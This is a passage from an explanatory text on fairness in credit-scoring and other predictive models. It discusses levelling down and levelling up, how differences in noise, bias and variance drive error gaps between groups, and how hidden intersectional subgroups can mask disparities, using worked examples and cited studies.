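Many lenders cannot use group membership in this way. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, note that people commonly read US credit law as forbidding separate models for different groups. They study a single linear model used for two groups, and find that the frontier is group-balanced if the groups' outcomes are about equally noisy. They also show that limited training data can raise one group's error while lowering the other's, even when the overall loss hardly changes. A bank may therefore end up with a different compromise between the groups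 than the one it intended.

Egalitarians have several replies to the levelling-down objection. Most of them value other things besides equality, so they can regard equal risks of 0.40 as better in one respect and much worse overall. Others object to how an inequality arose, for instance through careless data collection, and do not hold that equal outcomes are good in themselves. Making a system perform worse for one group can also sometimes help the other. If an employer has 100 jobs to fill and its screening system recognises good candidates in group 0 more reliably, recognising fewer of them leaves more places for group 1. Missing one patient's cancer does not help anyone else in this way. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down might sometimes be justifiable, but find that researchers in the field do not do the measurement and analysis needed to justify it. It seems right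 to expect such a justification from the bank too, which should be able to name someone who gains if it raises group 0's risk.

One way to rule out levelling down is to add a baseline. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines equality with a limit for each group, based on how well off the group would be without a fairness requirement. (The text requires that no group be "better off" than this, but the stated purpose only makes sense if it means "worse off".) Sometimes no predictor can meet both requirements. If group 1's risk cannot fall below 0.20 and group 0 already has a risk of 0.10, the bank has to give up either exact equality or the baseline.

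Mittelstadt and colleagues propose *levelling up*, which requires a minimum level of performance for every group instead of a small gap between groups. *OxonFair* (2024) is a software toolkit that implements this idea. In one demonstration on images of skin conditions, it requires the classifier to find at least 70% of the true cases in each group. It can also consider only changes that give more people a positive prediction, which prevents it from reaching equality by finding fewer true cases. The extra positive predictions will usually include some false alarms, so users have to monitor those too.

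*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that levelling up also does not specify what should be above the minimum, which could be the approval rate or the share of good payers approved. The same paper warns that other standards can level down too. If a rule requires an equal share of each group to be above some threshold of well-being, a designer can satisfy it by lowering that share in every group. A minimum also permits any inequality above it. For example, a ceiling of 0.25 on each group's risk would accept risks of 0.05 and 0.25, which a tight limit on σ would reject, so the two rules work better together.

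### Unequal predictability

Two groups can have equal risks for different reasons. Suppose the best possible predictor using the bank's records would err on 5% of group 0 and 15% of group 1, because the records contain more useful information about group 0. If the bank's predictor errs on 15% of each group, σ is zero, even though two thirds of the errors in group 0 were avoidable and the error rate in group 1 could not have been lower.

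Chen and colleagues divide each group's expected loss into three parts.

| Part | Where the error comes from | What may reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The available information does not determine the outcome | Recording more informative variables |
| Bias | The type of model cannot represent the best predictor | A more flexible type of model |
| Variance | The model depends on which people happened to be in the training sample | More training data, especially from the worse-served group |

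The gap between two groups is the absolute value of the sum of the differences in these parts:

|(N_0 − N_1) + (B_0 − B_1) + (V_0 − V_1)|

These differences can cancel, as they do in the example. Chen and colleagues also prove that if the noise differs between the groups, a model can have an expected gap of zero only if it gets more information or has more bias or variance than the best possible predictor. They observe that most fairness methods trade a difference in noise for a difference in bias or variance. So after the bank has used such a method, a small σ may mean only that its predictions for the more predictable group are now worse than they could be.

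Sam Corbett-Davies and his co-authors draw the stronger conclusion that equal error rates are a poor test of discrimination. Suppose the bank knows each applicant's true probability of repaying and approves everyone above 0.5. Every applicant's probability is either 0.9 or 0.1 in group 0, and either 0.8 or 0.2 in group 1. The error rates are then 0.10 and 0.20, although the bank's estimates are exact and it applies the same rule to everybody. Without better information, the bank could equalise the error rates only by knowingly making worse decisions about group 0.

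This argument shows that a gap does not prove that the bank discriminates, but the gap could still be harmful because applicants in group 1 bear twice as many errors, whatever the cause. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) rejects equal error rates as a definition of fairness, but says that a disparity in them often signals an underlying bias. Its own principle is that people should not face uneven risks of error *because of* their protected characteristics, so applying it requires investigating causes.

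Noise also results partly from choices about what to record. Fallah and colleagues cite evidence that credit scores are a noisier signal of default for historically underserved groups. If the bank relies on those scores, such a group's outcomes are harder to predict partly because of the scores, and not only because of the people. Records of rent payments, for instance, might make the group's outcomes easier to predict. The bank can use a gap between group risks to decide where to look for such information, and finding it could lower group 1's risk without raising anyone else's.

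Chen and colleagues found that more data often narrows the gaps between groups. On the Adult data, the gap between men and women in the rate of missed high earners fell by 40% when they increased the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people. They estimated that unlimited data of the same kind would still leave gaps of about 0.04 in missed high earners and 0.08 in false positives, and that closing these would require new variables or a different model. In predictions of book review ratings, the average squared error was 0.224 for male authors and 0.358 for female authors, and their estimates suggested that a larger sample of the less represented gender might close the gap.

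It is harder to tell how much of a gap is noise. With many variables, nobody can estimate the best achievable error reliably without further assumptions, and Chen and colleagues' three methods gave very different ranges for the same data. A bank that blames a gap on unpredictability can therefore seldom verify that claim. Comparing two models is easier, because the noise is the same for both and cancels out. If one model has a smaller gap without a higher risk for either group, at least part of the other model's gap was avoidable.

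### Groups that nobody listed

The bank can calculate σ only for the groups it has defined. Suppose it has equal numbers of younger men, older men, younger women and older women, with these error rates:

| | Younger | Older | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Women | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Everyone | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The standard deviation is zero for sex and zero for age, but 0.10 across the four combinations of sex and age. Kearns and colleagues called this problem fairness gerrymandering. When groups are weighted by population share, dividing them further can raise the standard deviation or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it.

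The categories can also leave people out. Meta's race measure has four groups (African American, Hispanic, White and "Other"), so differences among people in the last group do not affect it. The gender measure omits every impression that goes to a user of unknown gender, so Meta could meet the limit whatever happened to those users.

Rampisela and colleagues found that the spread between groups generally grew as they combined more attributes, while the spread within groups mostly stayed about the same. Part of the increase may be noise, because the 36 combinations in the job data had a median size of seven. Splitting the groups further would add more noise, so splitting until no differences remain within any group is not a solution.

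A more promising approach is to search for subgroups with unusually large gaps. On the Adult data, Chen and colleagues looked at managers and executives, who were 12% of the sample. Their classifier missed 41.2% of the high-income women in these jobs and 15.7% of the high-income men, a gap of more than 25 percentage points, compared with six points in the whole sample. They suggest that the census variables may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that more detailed job categories could help.

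Chen and colleagues also predicted which intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using doctors' and nurses' notes on 25,879 adults in five ethnic groups. An algorithm sorted the content of the notes into 50 topics, and the researchers compared error rates between ethnic groups within each topic. Many topics had similar rates across groups, but the rates ranged from 0.12 to 0.30 among cancer patients and from 0.05 to 0.20 among cardiac patients. An auditor who compared error rates only by ethnic group would have missed how much the disparity depended on the illness.

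Not every grouping deserves this attention, but anti-discrimination laws and the history of discrimination are reasons to start with sex, race and their combinations. A search like Chen and colleagues' can then suggest others. With 50 topics and five ethnic groups, however, some large differences will appear by chance, so the bank should check any gap found this way on a new sample of applicants before acting on it.
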